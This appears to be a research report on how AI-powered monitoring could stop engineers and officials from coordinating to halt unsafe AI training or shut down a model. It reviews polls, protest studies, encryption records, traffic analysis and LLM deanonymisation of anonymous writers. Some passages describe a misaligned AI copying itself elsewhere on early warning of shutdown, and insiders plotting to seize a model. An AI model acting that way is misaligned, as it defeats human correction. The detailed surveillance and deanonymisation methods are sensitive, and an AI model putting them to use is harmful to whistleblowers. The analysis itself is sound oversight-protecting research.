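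A sealed poll can help the ten engineers coordinate. An organiser they trust asks each of them, "Would you refuse if at least five others did?", keeps the answers secret and publishes only the total. If six or more say yes, each of them knows that at least five others are willing. If fewer do, nobody has to act and nobody learns who was willing, so saying yes carries no risk. Publishing the total to all ten at once also makes it common knowledge. In this respect the organiser resembles the mediator in the 2003 version of the email game.

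The poll does not force anyone to act, so an engineer who expects the others to lose their nerve will still keep working. The organiser also has to allow for false answers. If two of six yeses come from informers, only four engineers will walk out, two short of the six they need. A group that fears up to two informers should therefore wait for eight yeses.

Suppose a watcher reads the answers as they arrive and suspends each engineer who says yes, perhaps giving some other reason. After five suspensions, each of the remaining five has only four possible companions, too few for the refusal to go ahead. If only seven of the ten had been willing, two suspensions would have been enough to prevent it. If the watcher learned the answers only after all ten had stopped work, he would have to discipline the whole team at once, and training would already have halted.

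He may not need to suspend anyone. An engineer's answer changes the result only if exactly five of the other nine say yes. If she puts the chance of that at 20% and values a successful refusal at 10 on some scale, saying yes is worth 2 to her. If losing her job would be a loss of 50, even a 5% risk that her yes gets her dismissed is an expected loss of 2.5, so she says no. Because one answer among ten seldom decides the result, a small doubt about whether answers are secret can ruin the poll.

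### How quickly a group leaks

A poll or a chat is only as private as the devices people use for it. Suppose a watcher has a 5% chance of getting into each member's phone, independently of the others. The chance that a group of n people stays entirely unobserved is then 0.95 to the power n, which is about 60% for a group of 10 and about 8% for a group of 50. Once the group has 14 members, the watcher is more likely than not to have access to at least one phone. For a group of 50 to have a 90% chance of staying unobserved, the risk per phone would have to fall to about 0.2%.

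One compromised phone exposes everything written in a group chat, but only one person's answer in a sealed poll. If each of ten engineers has a 5% chance of having a compromised phone, the watcher has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one answer, but only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of seeing the five he needs to make the refusal impossible. The poll is therefore much harder to stop this way than a chat, unless the watcher gets into the organiser's computer or the possibility of a leak scares people into saying no.

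The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that each engineer's risk of being observed is independent of the others'. If all the engineers carry the same model of phone, one flaw may expose them all. With a 5% chance of such a flaw and no other risk, a group of any size would stay unobserved 95% of the time, and the watcher would see everything the other 5%. A watcher who concentrates on the safety team would also have more than a 5% chance of reading the messages he most wants to see.

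Leaks also favour small conspiracies over broad resistance. On these figures, ten people plotting to seize control of a model would probably go unnoticed, while 50 colleagues trying to stop them would almost certainly be discovered. Monitoring everyone equally could therefore hinder the people resisting misuse more than those committing it. This assumes the plotters need fewer people, which is likely if AI does much of their work.

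### Private answers and a public result

Privacy alone would not enable the ten engineers to act together. If the organiser collected ten yeses and told nobody, training would continue. If he told each engineer separately, in confidence, that there was enough support, each would know that the group could act but not whether the others had heard. In Chwe's terms, the organiser has to make the total public while keeping each engineer's answer private.

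Secret ballots already work this way, and so does information escrow, in which a third party holds complaints until enough of them match. These models require both private conversation and a way to announce a result that everyone believes and the watcher can't block or forge. A channel designed only to hide conversations would meet just the first requirement. The second might be harder to meet when an AI controls the company's chat and email.

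Publicity is riskier when the aim is to shut down an AI that could use early warning to copy itself elsewhere. In that case the announcement should not come before the shutdown, and a few people with the authority to act might do better than a large group that has to build common knowledge first.

A poll is also a poor substitute for a conversation because it gives nobody the chance to correct a colleague's mistaken suspicion. The engineers might all vote to stop a harmless model. Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and works out only what they add up to, so his mathematics would apply equally well to ten people deciding whether to steal a model.

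### When a helpful AI cannot keep quiet

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that an AI that knows the facts and wants to help one side can leave that side worse off just by being there. This is a reason for caution about giving the organiser's job to a friendly AI, which could read everyone's messages, work out how many people object and tell them when there are enough.

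In one of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker does not know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets from each choice.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
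| None | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker can only compare average payoffs, which are 0.5 for a major attack, 1.5 for a minor one and 1 for no attack. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Suppose there is now an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and always tries to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the AI stays silent. The attacker knows that it would have spoken up for a strong defender, so he takes its silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

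If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case, the defender's payoff would return to 2. A promise alone would not be enough, because the AI would have an incentive to break it whenever the defender turned out to be strong. Private advice can also harm the defender. In another of their games, the AI can talk to the defender alone, but the defender's payoff still falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects the advice and adjusts to it.

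In the engineers' case, the engineers are the defender and a chief executive is the attacker, who decides whether to dismiss all of them, discipline a few or leave them alone. If he knows that a sympathetic AI has read their messages and would announce strong support, he can infer from its silence that support is weak. He could not infer this if the AI had never read them. This is a reason to keep even a trustworthy AI out of the channel, including one that is aligned and does not work for the chief executive.

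This argument is narrow, though. Mattsson and colleagues show that such games exist, not that they are common, and their model has a single defender, whereas the engineers are a group that must coordinate. The same paper includes a game in which an AI that reveals some facts and withholds others raises the defender's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4.

A human organiser can have the same problem. If the chief executive knows about the poll and that the organiser announces only totals of six or more, he can infer from the organiser's silence that at most five engineers are willing to refuse. He can't infer this if he never learns of the poll.

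## Field studies and experiments on surveillance, speech and protest

In the models, a watcher does best by keeping people from learning how many others would join them. Economists and political scientists have looked for this in real populations, mostly in authoritarian states, where the watchers were censors, informers and police with cameras rather than an AI reading private messages. Some studies measure whether people gathered to protest, while others measure what people read, searched for or said on their own when they thought someone might be watching.

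### What Chinese censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which ones had disappeared. For each sudden surge of posts about one subject, they compared the share that censors deleted during the surge with the share they deleted at other times. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, the share deleted rose by 27 percentage points on average when the subject was an event that might bring people onto the streets. It fell by 1 point when the subject was a government policy and by 4 when it was other news.

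King and colleagues found that posts attacking the state and its leaders, even viciously, were no more likely to be deleted than other posts. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that after police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and deletions rose sharply. King attributes the rise in deletions to the chance that the arrest would set off protests.

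Chinese censors removed about 80% of posts about politically dangerous events, whether the writer sided with the state or with its critics, compared with about 10% of posts on other subjects. They therefore deleted far more than calls to gather, although people often sum up this research by saying that the censors allow complaints and delete such calls. The pattern makes sense if the censors wanted to prevent common knowledge, since even a post saying the police were right to arrest Ai Weiwei shows readers that everyone is talking about the arrest. An employer with the same policy would let an engineer complain about safety for years and step in only when her colleagues began discussing it with one another.

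King, Pan and Roberts followed up with an experiment, published in 2014 as *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, because posts about protests might differ from other posts in ways they had not measured. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts, varying at random whether a post concerned an event with the potential for collective action and whether it supported the government. The censors were much more likely to remove posts about such events, and again let criticism of the government through. The team also set up its own social media site in China and bought the censorship software that Chinese firms sell to site owners, to see how it worked.

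Other researchers dispute how tolerant the censors are. Chinese officials sometimes ask the public to comment on a policy, and Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue that the state had asked for some of the criticism that survived. The 2013 figures may therefore understate the risk to uninvited critics. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King's explanation with that of Tai (2014), who thinks the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations are hard to separate because an event that draws a crowd usually embarrasses the government too.

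The larger weakness of this research as evidence about private communication is that all these posts were public. It shows what a well-staffed state thought worth suppressing, but not that the deletions prevented any protests, or what the same state would have done with private messages.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, come closer to measuring whether AI surveillance works. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases from facial-recognition companies. Police forces bought more of the technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading because the places with the most AI would also be those with the most unrest.

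The researchers addressed this problem by using the weather. Some weather makes people more likely to protest, particularly when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. If police AI prevents unrest, such weather should produce less of it where the police have already bought a lot of AI. The researchers found that where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of the weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by more than half, while cameras without the software made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so it is unlikely that places were calmer simply because they had modern, well-run local governments.

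Although the weather was random, the purchases of facial recognition were not. Police forces that buy it may also be cracking down in other ways, which may explain some of the reduction in unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested two alternative explanations, local politicians' career ambitions and the hiring of more police, and neither explained the result. The basic estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers prefer, though it becomes more precise when the researchers account for differences in population.

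Facial recognition identifies people who have arrived at a protest or are about to, but it cannot reveal that ten colleagues are wondering whether to refuse an order. It does make protesting riskier, and the model of regime strength predicts the observed drop in unrest. Reading messages could let a watcher act before anyone had gathered, but we cannot tell from this study how much sooner that would be.

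A lesser finding of the paper is that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is a small, real example of AI replacing people who might refuse to cooperate, which Forethought fears could make coups easier.

### Informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers who reported on their neighbours and workmates. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) examined what later happened in the places that had the most informers per resident. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already unhappy, so the researchers compared places on either side of administrative borders, where the density of informers differed more because of how the Stasi was organised than because of who lived there.

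After German reunification, people in more heavily spied-on places had less trust in each other and in institutions. In a 2016 version of the study, Lichter and colleagues also found less social activity, higher unemployment and more people moving away. The departures make the other findings harder to interpret. If the people who left were more trusting, average trust would have fallen even if no individual had become less trusting.

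An employee who wants to know whether her colleagues share her doubts has to trust the first one she asks. If years of monitoring wear that trust away, few employees may use a private channel that their company later gives them. But distrust did not save the East German government, which fell in 1989 after mass street demonstrations despite its many informers.

Surveillance may provoke protest. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* used secret-police files from communist Poland and found that communities with more secret police officers protested more but committed less sabotage. To separate cause from effect, it relied on where the Church happened to send priests who were secretly spies. Interviews and archives suggested that being watched made people angry and gave them a reason to show publicly which side they were on. A later correction weakened the result. In one supplementary analysis,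 the effect on protest was significant only at the 10% level, and in another, neither the effect on protest nor the effect on sabotage was still significant.

If the Polish pattern is real, it may reflect how much secrecy each activity needs. Sabotage fails if the police learn of the plan, while the organizers of a march have to publicize it. Shutting down an AI system that could copy itself elsewhere is more like sabotage in its need for secrecy, although the people doing it may have every right to.

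### Protest on channels the state could read

Protests that people organised more or less in the open are the strongest evidence against the claim that people *need* private communication. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied VK, Russia's most popular social network, during the protests that followed fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary elections.

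Cities with many VK users might have protested anyway, because their residents were younger or more interested in politics. To isolate VK's effect, Enikolopov and colleagues used chance differences in how the network first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first admitted mainly students there, who signed up their friends and relatives at home. A city that happened to send many students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, while sending students a few years earlier or later made no such difference. The researchers estimated that 10% more VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%.

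In 2023 they published a correction. They had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities, which distorted two of their control variables, each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the method no longer worked. The score for how well Durov's fellow students predicted VK use fell from 11 to 0.7, when researchers usually want about 10 or more.

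Enikolopov and colleagues attribute this to the two straight-line distances being almost perfectly correlated, which makes it hard to isolate their effects in a calculation that includes both. With driving distances instead, the score rises to 14 and the results return to roughly their earlier levels, about 4 percentage points and 18%. Driving distance is a sensible choice, since students at the time probably travelled by road, but the researchers made it after seeing the original method fail. The study gives stronger evidence that VK increased protest than of how large the increase was, because the effect on the chance of a protest could plausibly be anything from under 2 percentage points to more than 11.

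VK most likely increased protest by helping people who were already angry to organise, and by letting them see which of their friends were going. It does not seem to have turned people against the government, since cities with more users gave pro-government candidates a larger share of the vote. In larger cities, there was less protest where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud widely on both. VK made a difference only once enough of a city used it, much as a threshold model would predict.

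Mobile phones had a similar but more limited effect in Africa. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared the spread of phone coverage with reports of protests from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone masts, so places with frequent storms got coverage more slowly, and the researchers used this to isolate the effect of phones. When a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Phones made no difference in good economic years and had no effect on average over the whole period.

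Most of these phones were on 2G networks, which carry calls, texts and very basic internet access. Operators can read texts sent over 2G, and governments often control or regulate the operators. The effect was still stronger in countries that were not democracies. The main doubt about the study is whether places with phones had more protests or news agencies just heard about more of them. Survey data reduce this doubt, because people's own accounts of whether they had protested followed the same pattern as the news reports.

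Manacorda and Tesei use the same survey to test the threshold models' assumption that people are more likely to protest when more others do. They found that when the share of fellow citizens protesting rose by 10 percentage points, each person became about 6.5 points more likely to join in. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (2019) found the opposite in a Hong Kong experiment, reported in *Protests as Strategic Games*. They told students how many of their fellow students planned to go on an anti-government march. Students who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt they would not be missed. Similarly, if an organiser announces that eight people said yes in a sealed poll, some of the eight might not take part because they expect the others to.

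Enikolopov and colleagues mention several other cases of open organising, though the evidence of cause and effect is weaker in each than in their own study. Activity on Twitter preceded the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square, collective action in China was more common where more people used the microblogging site Weibo, and consumers organised a successful boycott on Facebook.

So people can organise on channels that a hostile government can read, which rules out the strictest version of the claim that private communication is necessary. These cases are weaker evidence about a future in which AI reads everything, for two reasons. The first is that these protesters were still protected by a shortage of staff to read every message, and AI removes that protection. Russian officials could look at any public page on VK in 2011, and an African telephone company could have pulled up a particular customer's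 texts, but neither had enough people to read them all.

The other reason is that none of these studies measures whether the protesters achieved their aims. The Russian crowds did not get the election annulled, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency the following spring.

### Reading and speaking alone

Research on individuals mostly concerns what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. Much of this research was done after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the agency was collecting.

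Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, before and after the disclosures. Visits fell by between a fifth and a third, depending on the measure, and a rising trend became a falling one. Because everyone learned about the surveillance at the same time, the study cannot compare people who knew about it with people who didn't. Readers may also have lost some interest in terrorism for other reasons, though articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

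*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) is a similar study of 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. People rated how sensitive each term was, and searches fell for terms that might get a user into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches on embarrassing personal subjects fell as well. Google publishes only relative figures for each term, so the study can't distinguish people who stopped looking from people who switched to a search engine they trusted to be more private.

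Both studies recorded what people actually did, whereas Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, recorded only what 255 people said they would do. She reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government might be monitoring them. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mattered mainly for people who thought such surveillance was justified, and they became less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. People who hold a minority view and broadly trust the authorities may therefore be among the first to go quiet, which would be bad for a company whose safety staff are mostly loyal employees with an unpopular worry.

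It may also matter whether a person or a machine does the monitoring. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with a total of almost 1,200 people. Participants recalled being monitored, came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm supposedly assessed them, or imagined working in a call centre. Those monitored by an algorithm generally felt less free and more inclined to resist than those monitored by a person. In the idea-generating experiments, they also did worse at the task. In one of these, more than 30% criticised the monitoring when an algorithm did it, compared with about 7% when a person did. People minded the algorithm less when the experimenters described it as a way to help them improve rather than to judge them.

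These experiments come closest to the engineer's position because the participants knew that an algorithm was watching them. But they had little to lose by complaining, and nobody asked them to confide in a colleague. A better test would give each member of a team a different piece of evidence that a product was unsafe and a real reason to fear the boss. It would tell some teams that an AI read their chat, others that a manager did, and others that nobody did. The researchers could count how many teams put the evidence together and stopped the product.

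### Two ways for monitoring to work

The studies of individuals and of groups concern different mechanisms. A chilling effect depends on people believing that someone is watching. If a company secretly installed an AI monitor, the engineer would send her message as freely as before, but her employer could still use what he learned to break up the group she was forming. A company that announces its monitoring also gets the chilling effect, but it risks the resentment that Schlund and Zitek measured and that may have led Poles to protest.

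The two mechanisms also affect different stages of correction. Someone who is afraid to look up a suspicious subject may never notice that anything is wrong. The Wikipedia and Google studies suggest this happens to some extent, though most people kept reading and searching. Censors and police with facial recognition made it harder for people who had already noticed a problem to agree or to act. The evidence on this second mechanism is more worrying for anyone who wants to correct an AI system, because the people running the surveillance evidently thought it was worth a great deal of money, and in the Chinese police study it seems to have worked.

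### From citizens to employees and officials

All the group studies concern large populations facing a state. Someone in a crowd of thousands can hope that the police won't pick her out, but ten engineers protesting at work can't, because their employer knows all their names and can call each of them to a meeting the same afternoon. The employer also owns the chat service, so it can monitor them without cameras or informers. In these respects, employees are more exposed than the citizens of an authoritarian state, and they may achieve less through open protest than its successes elsewhere suggest.

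The penalties are much lighter, however. An employee risks her job, but a good AI engineer can usually find another. She can also talk to newspapers that her employer doesn't control, and her employer may badly need her to stay. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. They had organised the protest within days, largely using Google's own mailing lists and shared documents. Google did not stop them and agreed to some of their demands. Two of the organisers, including Meredith Whittaker, who now runs Signal, later accused the company of retaliating against them, which it denied.

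The walkout shows that staff can organise in view of their employer when the employer tolerates it or is slow to react. It took place before companies had AI that could summarise a mailing list for an executive each morning, and a public walkout does not depend on surprise. The findings on open protest therefore apply best to employees who want to put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, and less well to a small team trying to find out, before anyone can stop them, whether an executive has tampered with a safety test.

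These findings apply least to people dealing with a misaligned AI. Protest works by persuading or frightening those in charge, or by making soldiers and officials doubt whose side they should be on. A crowd outside a data centre might have that effect on the company's directors, but there is no reason to expect it to change what the AI does. Officials preparing a shutdown need only enough time before the AI learns of the plan, not a crowd. Of all this research, only the Polish result on sabotage concerns action that fails if the watcher learns of it beforehand, and that result only partly held after the study was corrected.

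## Laboratory tests of what AI can learn from encrypted or anonymous communication

A watcher can detect people who are preparing a shutdown, or just sharing observations about a model, without reading their messages. Suppose the engineer has moved to an end-to-end encrypted app on her own phone. A watcher could try to break the encryption, infer something from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic, or, if she posts a warning anonymously, work out who wrote it. Researchers have tested AI on all three tasks, mostly using data that they had generated or disguised for the tests.

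### Breaking the cipher

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to break a larger RSA number than anyone had publicly broken before. RSA is one of the oldest ways to encrypt a message to a stranger. The recipient publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her. Whoever finds the primes can decrypt it. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes of the 896-bit challenge number, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

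The factoring of RSA-896 was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). It took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). A GPU-year is the work that one graphics processor of the kind used for AI does in a year. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on these processors, which saved a skilled programmer a lot of work. It did not find a new way to factor numbers, so the usual estimates of how quickly factoring gets harder as numbers get larger still apply.

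The best known method factors N in time roughly proportional to exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years, which a company with a large data centre could supply. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes over 30 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, or about a trillion GPU-years.

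The record has little bearing on messaging apps, because Signal and WhatsApp don't rely on RSA to keep messages secret. They use the exchange of remainders described earlier, but with points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of g, and the factoring method doesn't work on those points. Many systems switched from RSA to elliptic curves because factoring had become easier, as *quadratic sieve* explains. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking an 862-bit RSA key, the size of the previous record, is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit secret. Breaking the curve that Signal uses is thought to be about as hard as guessing a 128-bit secret, which would take 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion, times as much work.

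An announcement on 5 December 2026 may matter more to these apps. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, but they did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot assume that elliptic curves are safe. Both companies want a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, which they say does not share the weaknesses. Amazon and Apple have joined the US National Security Agency in urging a quick change, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026).

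Signal began that change in 2023. It now combines an elliptic-curve exchange with a post-quantum one, and an eavesdropper has to break both to get the key. The post-quantum exchange relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard in so many dimensions.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum method, found with unreleased Claude models, for attacking the type of lattice used in the main post-quantum standards. The attack is so far only theoretical and would need a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, concluded that against today's standards the method needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The finding matters because larger keys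 add less security against such an attack than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects people to improve the method and recommends hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reported that reviewers consider current data safe.

AI-generated attacks also need careful checking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier results, an attack that significantly weakened a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher many apps use to encrypt text. Neither affected a system in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. Anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code, as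 with HAWK, but a claim that an attack on AES has become somewhat faster is much harder to confirm.

A watcher can also store encrypted messages today and decrypt them if the cipher fails later. This risk is small for people who need only a few days of secrecy to shut down a model, but greater for a whistleblower whose employer could still sue her in five years.

### Guessing the topic of a conversation with a chatbot

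Even when encryption works, a network operator can record the size and time of each packet, the small unit in which data travels. This information is unusually revealing when somebody is talking to a chatbot, because the chatbot sends its answer in pieces as it writes, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. TLS, the standard encryption between a browser and a website, hides the content of each piece but not its length, because it adds the same number of bytes to each one.

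*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether a computer could recognise the topic of a conversation with a language model from the sizes of the encrypted packets and the pauses between them. The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 differently worded questions about it. They put each question 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They also inserted extra spaces in the questions so that providers would not reuse a stored answer.

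The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier (programs that sort examples into categories) to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing, so the classifiers had to detect the topic in wording that was absent from the training data.

In such a test, precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. A strict classifier usually has high precision and low recall, because it flags only the clearest cases. McDonald and Bar Or combined precision at every level of recall into one score, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Their best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and between 71% and 94% for the others. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target topic.

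Someone monitoring a real network would face far more ordinary conversations than target ones, so the researchers estimated how well the classifiers would do with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%, which means catching one target conversation in five with no false alarms. For eight of those, it was still 100% at a recall of 50%. Projected precision was much lower for other models. It fell to 4% at a recall of 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and was never above 0.1% for Amazon's Nova Lite.

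The pair began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft later copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. Providers can also send several tokens together or mix in fake packets, but fake packets double or triple the traffic.

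None of these defences worked completely. On one Microsoft-hosted model, random text reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even a small drop can make a large difference when targets are rare. In the main test, a model with a score of about 93% had a projected precision of just 2.3% at 10% recall. This helps explain why Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service. But a watcher with more data might do better. When McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with a single model, the classifiers kept improving as they trained on more of them.

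If the engineer asks a chatbot over the office wifi how the law protects whistleblowers, her employer might learn the topic this way. He would first have to choose that topic and train a classifier for the model she uses. Monitoring her work laptop would probably be easier, and the chatbot's provider can read the question anyway. The method also doesn't apply directly to messages between people, because a phone normally sends a finished message all at once. The watcher then sees one size and one time rather than a sequence of hundreds.

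### Messaging apps, Tor and unfamiliar networks

The timing of messages between two people reveals more than any single message. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (Cherubin, 2026) illustrates this with an example, rather than an experiment, in which someone exchanges bursts of encrypted messages late every night. An observer could gradually work out when she sleeps, how her social life is organised and perhaps who her closest friends are.

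A watcher with an informer in a group chat knows when each message was sent and roughly how large it was, and can look for phones that received data of matching sizes at the same times. Bahramali and colleagues showed in 2020 that this could identify members and administrators of channels on encrypted messaging apps such as Telegram. The informer can already read the conversation, so the new information is the identities of people who joined under false names. Cover traffic, dummy messages that hide the real ones, makes the matching harder.

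Tor offers more protection against a network observer by passing a user's traffic through several volunteers' computers, so that nobody watching a single point can tell who is communicating with whom. But each website produces a characteristic pattern of packets as it loads. In website fingerprinting, an attacker records these patterns in advance and compares a user's encrypted traffic with them. Cherubin says such attacks have reached almost 100% accuracy in the laboratory.

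Attacks are harder in real life mainly because people visit millions of pages the attacker has never recorded. An ordinary classifier may match such a page to the most similar recorded page, which produces a false alarm. Cherubin tried conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible websites instead of a single guess. The attacker chooses an acceptable error rate, and on average the correct site will be missing from the set no more often than that. If no recorded site fits, the set can be empty.

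The test used 1,000 recorded visits to each of 95 websites that the attacker was monitoring, and 40,716 visits to other sites. Once the permitted error rate exceeded about 1.5%, the sets for unmonitored sites contained fewer than one website on average, so an empty set was a useful sign that the visit was to an unmonitored site. The attacker didn't need examples of unmonitored sites for training.

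The guarantee holds only if the attacked traffic resembles the training traffic. Laboratory recordings often come from one computer with one browser over a short period, while real websites change and real users have different equipment. Cherubin accepts that it is unclear whether fingerprinting works outside the laboratory, and cites earlier measurements on Tor which suggest that it may succeed only against a small number of people or pages. That is a limitation for a government trying to follow every Tor user, but a company checking whether any of ten engineers has visited a regulator's whistleblower page is much closer to the conditions in which fingerprinting works.

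Newer methods need less preparation for each network. *GETA* (Gunasekara, Masood and Kanhere, 2026) describes a system that learns to classify new kinds of encrypted traffic from a handful of examples, using only the size, direction and timing of packets. During training, it works through many small classification tasks and adjusts its starting point so that a few more training steps are enough for the next task. Given a new group of apps, it converts each app's examples into lists of numbers and averages them into a prototype. It then assigns each new piece of traffic to the app with the nearest prototype.

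Gunasekara and colleagues always trained the system on one dataset and tested it on another. In one test, they trained it on traffic from phones using NordVPN, a commercial service that sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel, and tested it on traffic from phones without a VPN. They measured the results with an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With five examples of each app, the system scored 0.92 when choosing between two apps, 0.70 with 20 apps and 0.54 with 100. With ten examples of each, the score for 100 apps rose to 0.65.

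A score of 0.54 is far better than the roughly 0.01 expected from guessing among 100 apps, but it is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone based on one observation. GETA identifies apps and devices, not what people say. It also did poorly with 100 packets or fewer, and a short text message usually needs fewer than 100. An employer might use it to learn that the engineer had opened an encrypted messaging app on the office network. If the company treats using such an app as suspicious, that could be enough to make her a target.

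Eavesdroppers who don't control the network have a harder job. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of eavesdroppers who only listen. It found that 5G phones are difficult to monitor over the air because masts aim their signals at particular phones, and an outsider who does pick up a signal generally can't separate one user's packets from another's. Classifiers trained on one model of phone also tend to work badly on others. These obstacles protect people from outsiders but not from the phone company, which can record each customer's traffic inside its own network.

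### Identifying an anonymous writer

The engineer might instead publish her concerns under a false name. People who do this have mostly relied on the many hours a skilled investigator would need to find them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI has removed that protection.

In their first experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI model summarised what each user had written and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers then asked an AI agent with web access to work out who each person was. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, a precision of 90%. For most of the others it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

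For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues did not try to identify people posting anonymously on Hacker News. Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the AI agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. Li had earlier recovered six identities from 24 of the interviews. Lermen and colleagues' result broadly agrees with Li's, but both concern people whose research was described in published papers that an agent could find.

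Because an agent's web searches are hard to study, the researchers also built a method with four separate stages. They started with a known person's LinkedIn profile and used the method to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for that person's disguised one.

In the first stage, a language model turns years of comments into a short profile of the writer, such as a Python programmer in Lyon who used to work in insurance and keeps bees. In the second, the computer searches for similar profiles by converting each one into a list of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest candidates. In the third, one model reasons about which of the 100 is the best match, and a stronger model compares the two profiles in detail. In the last stage, calibration, the model gives its confidence in the match, and the attacker ignores any match below a chosen level. Raising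 that level reduces both identifications and mistakes.

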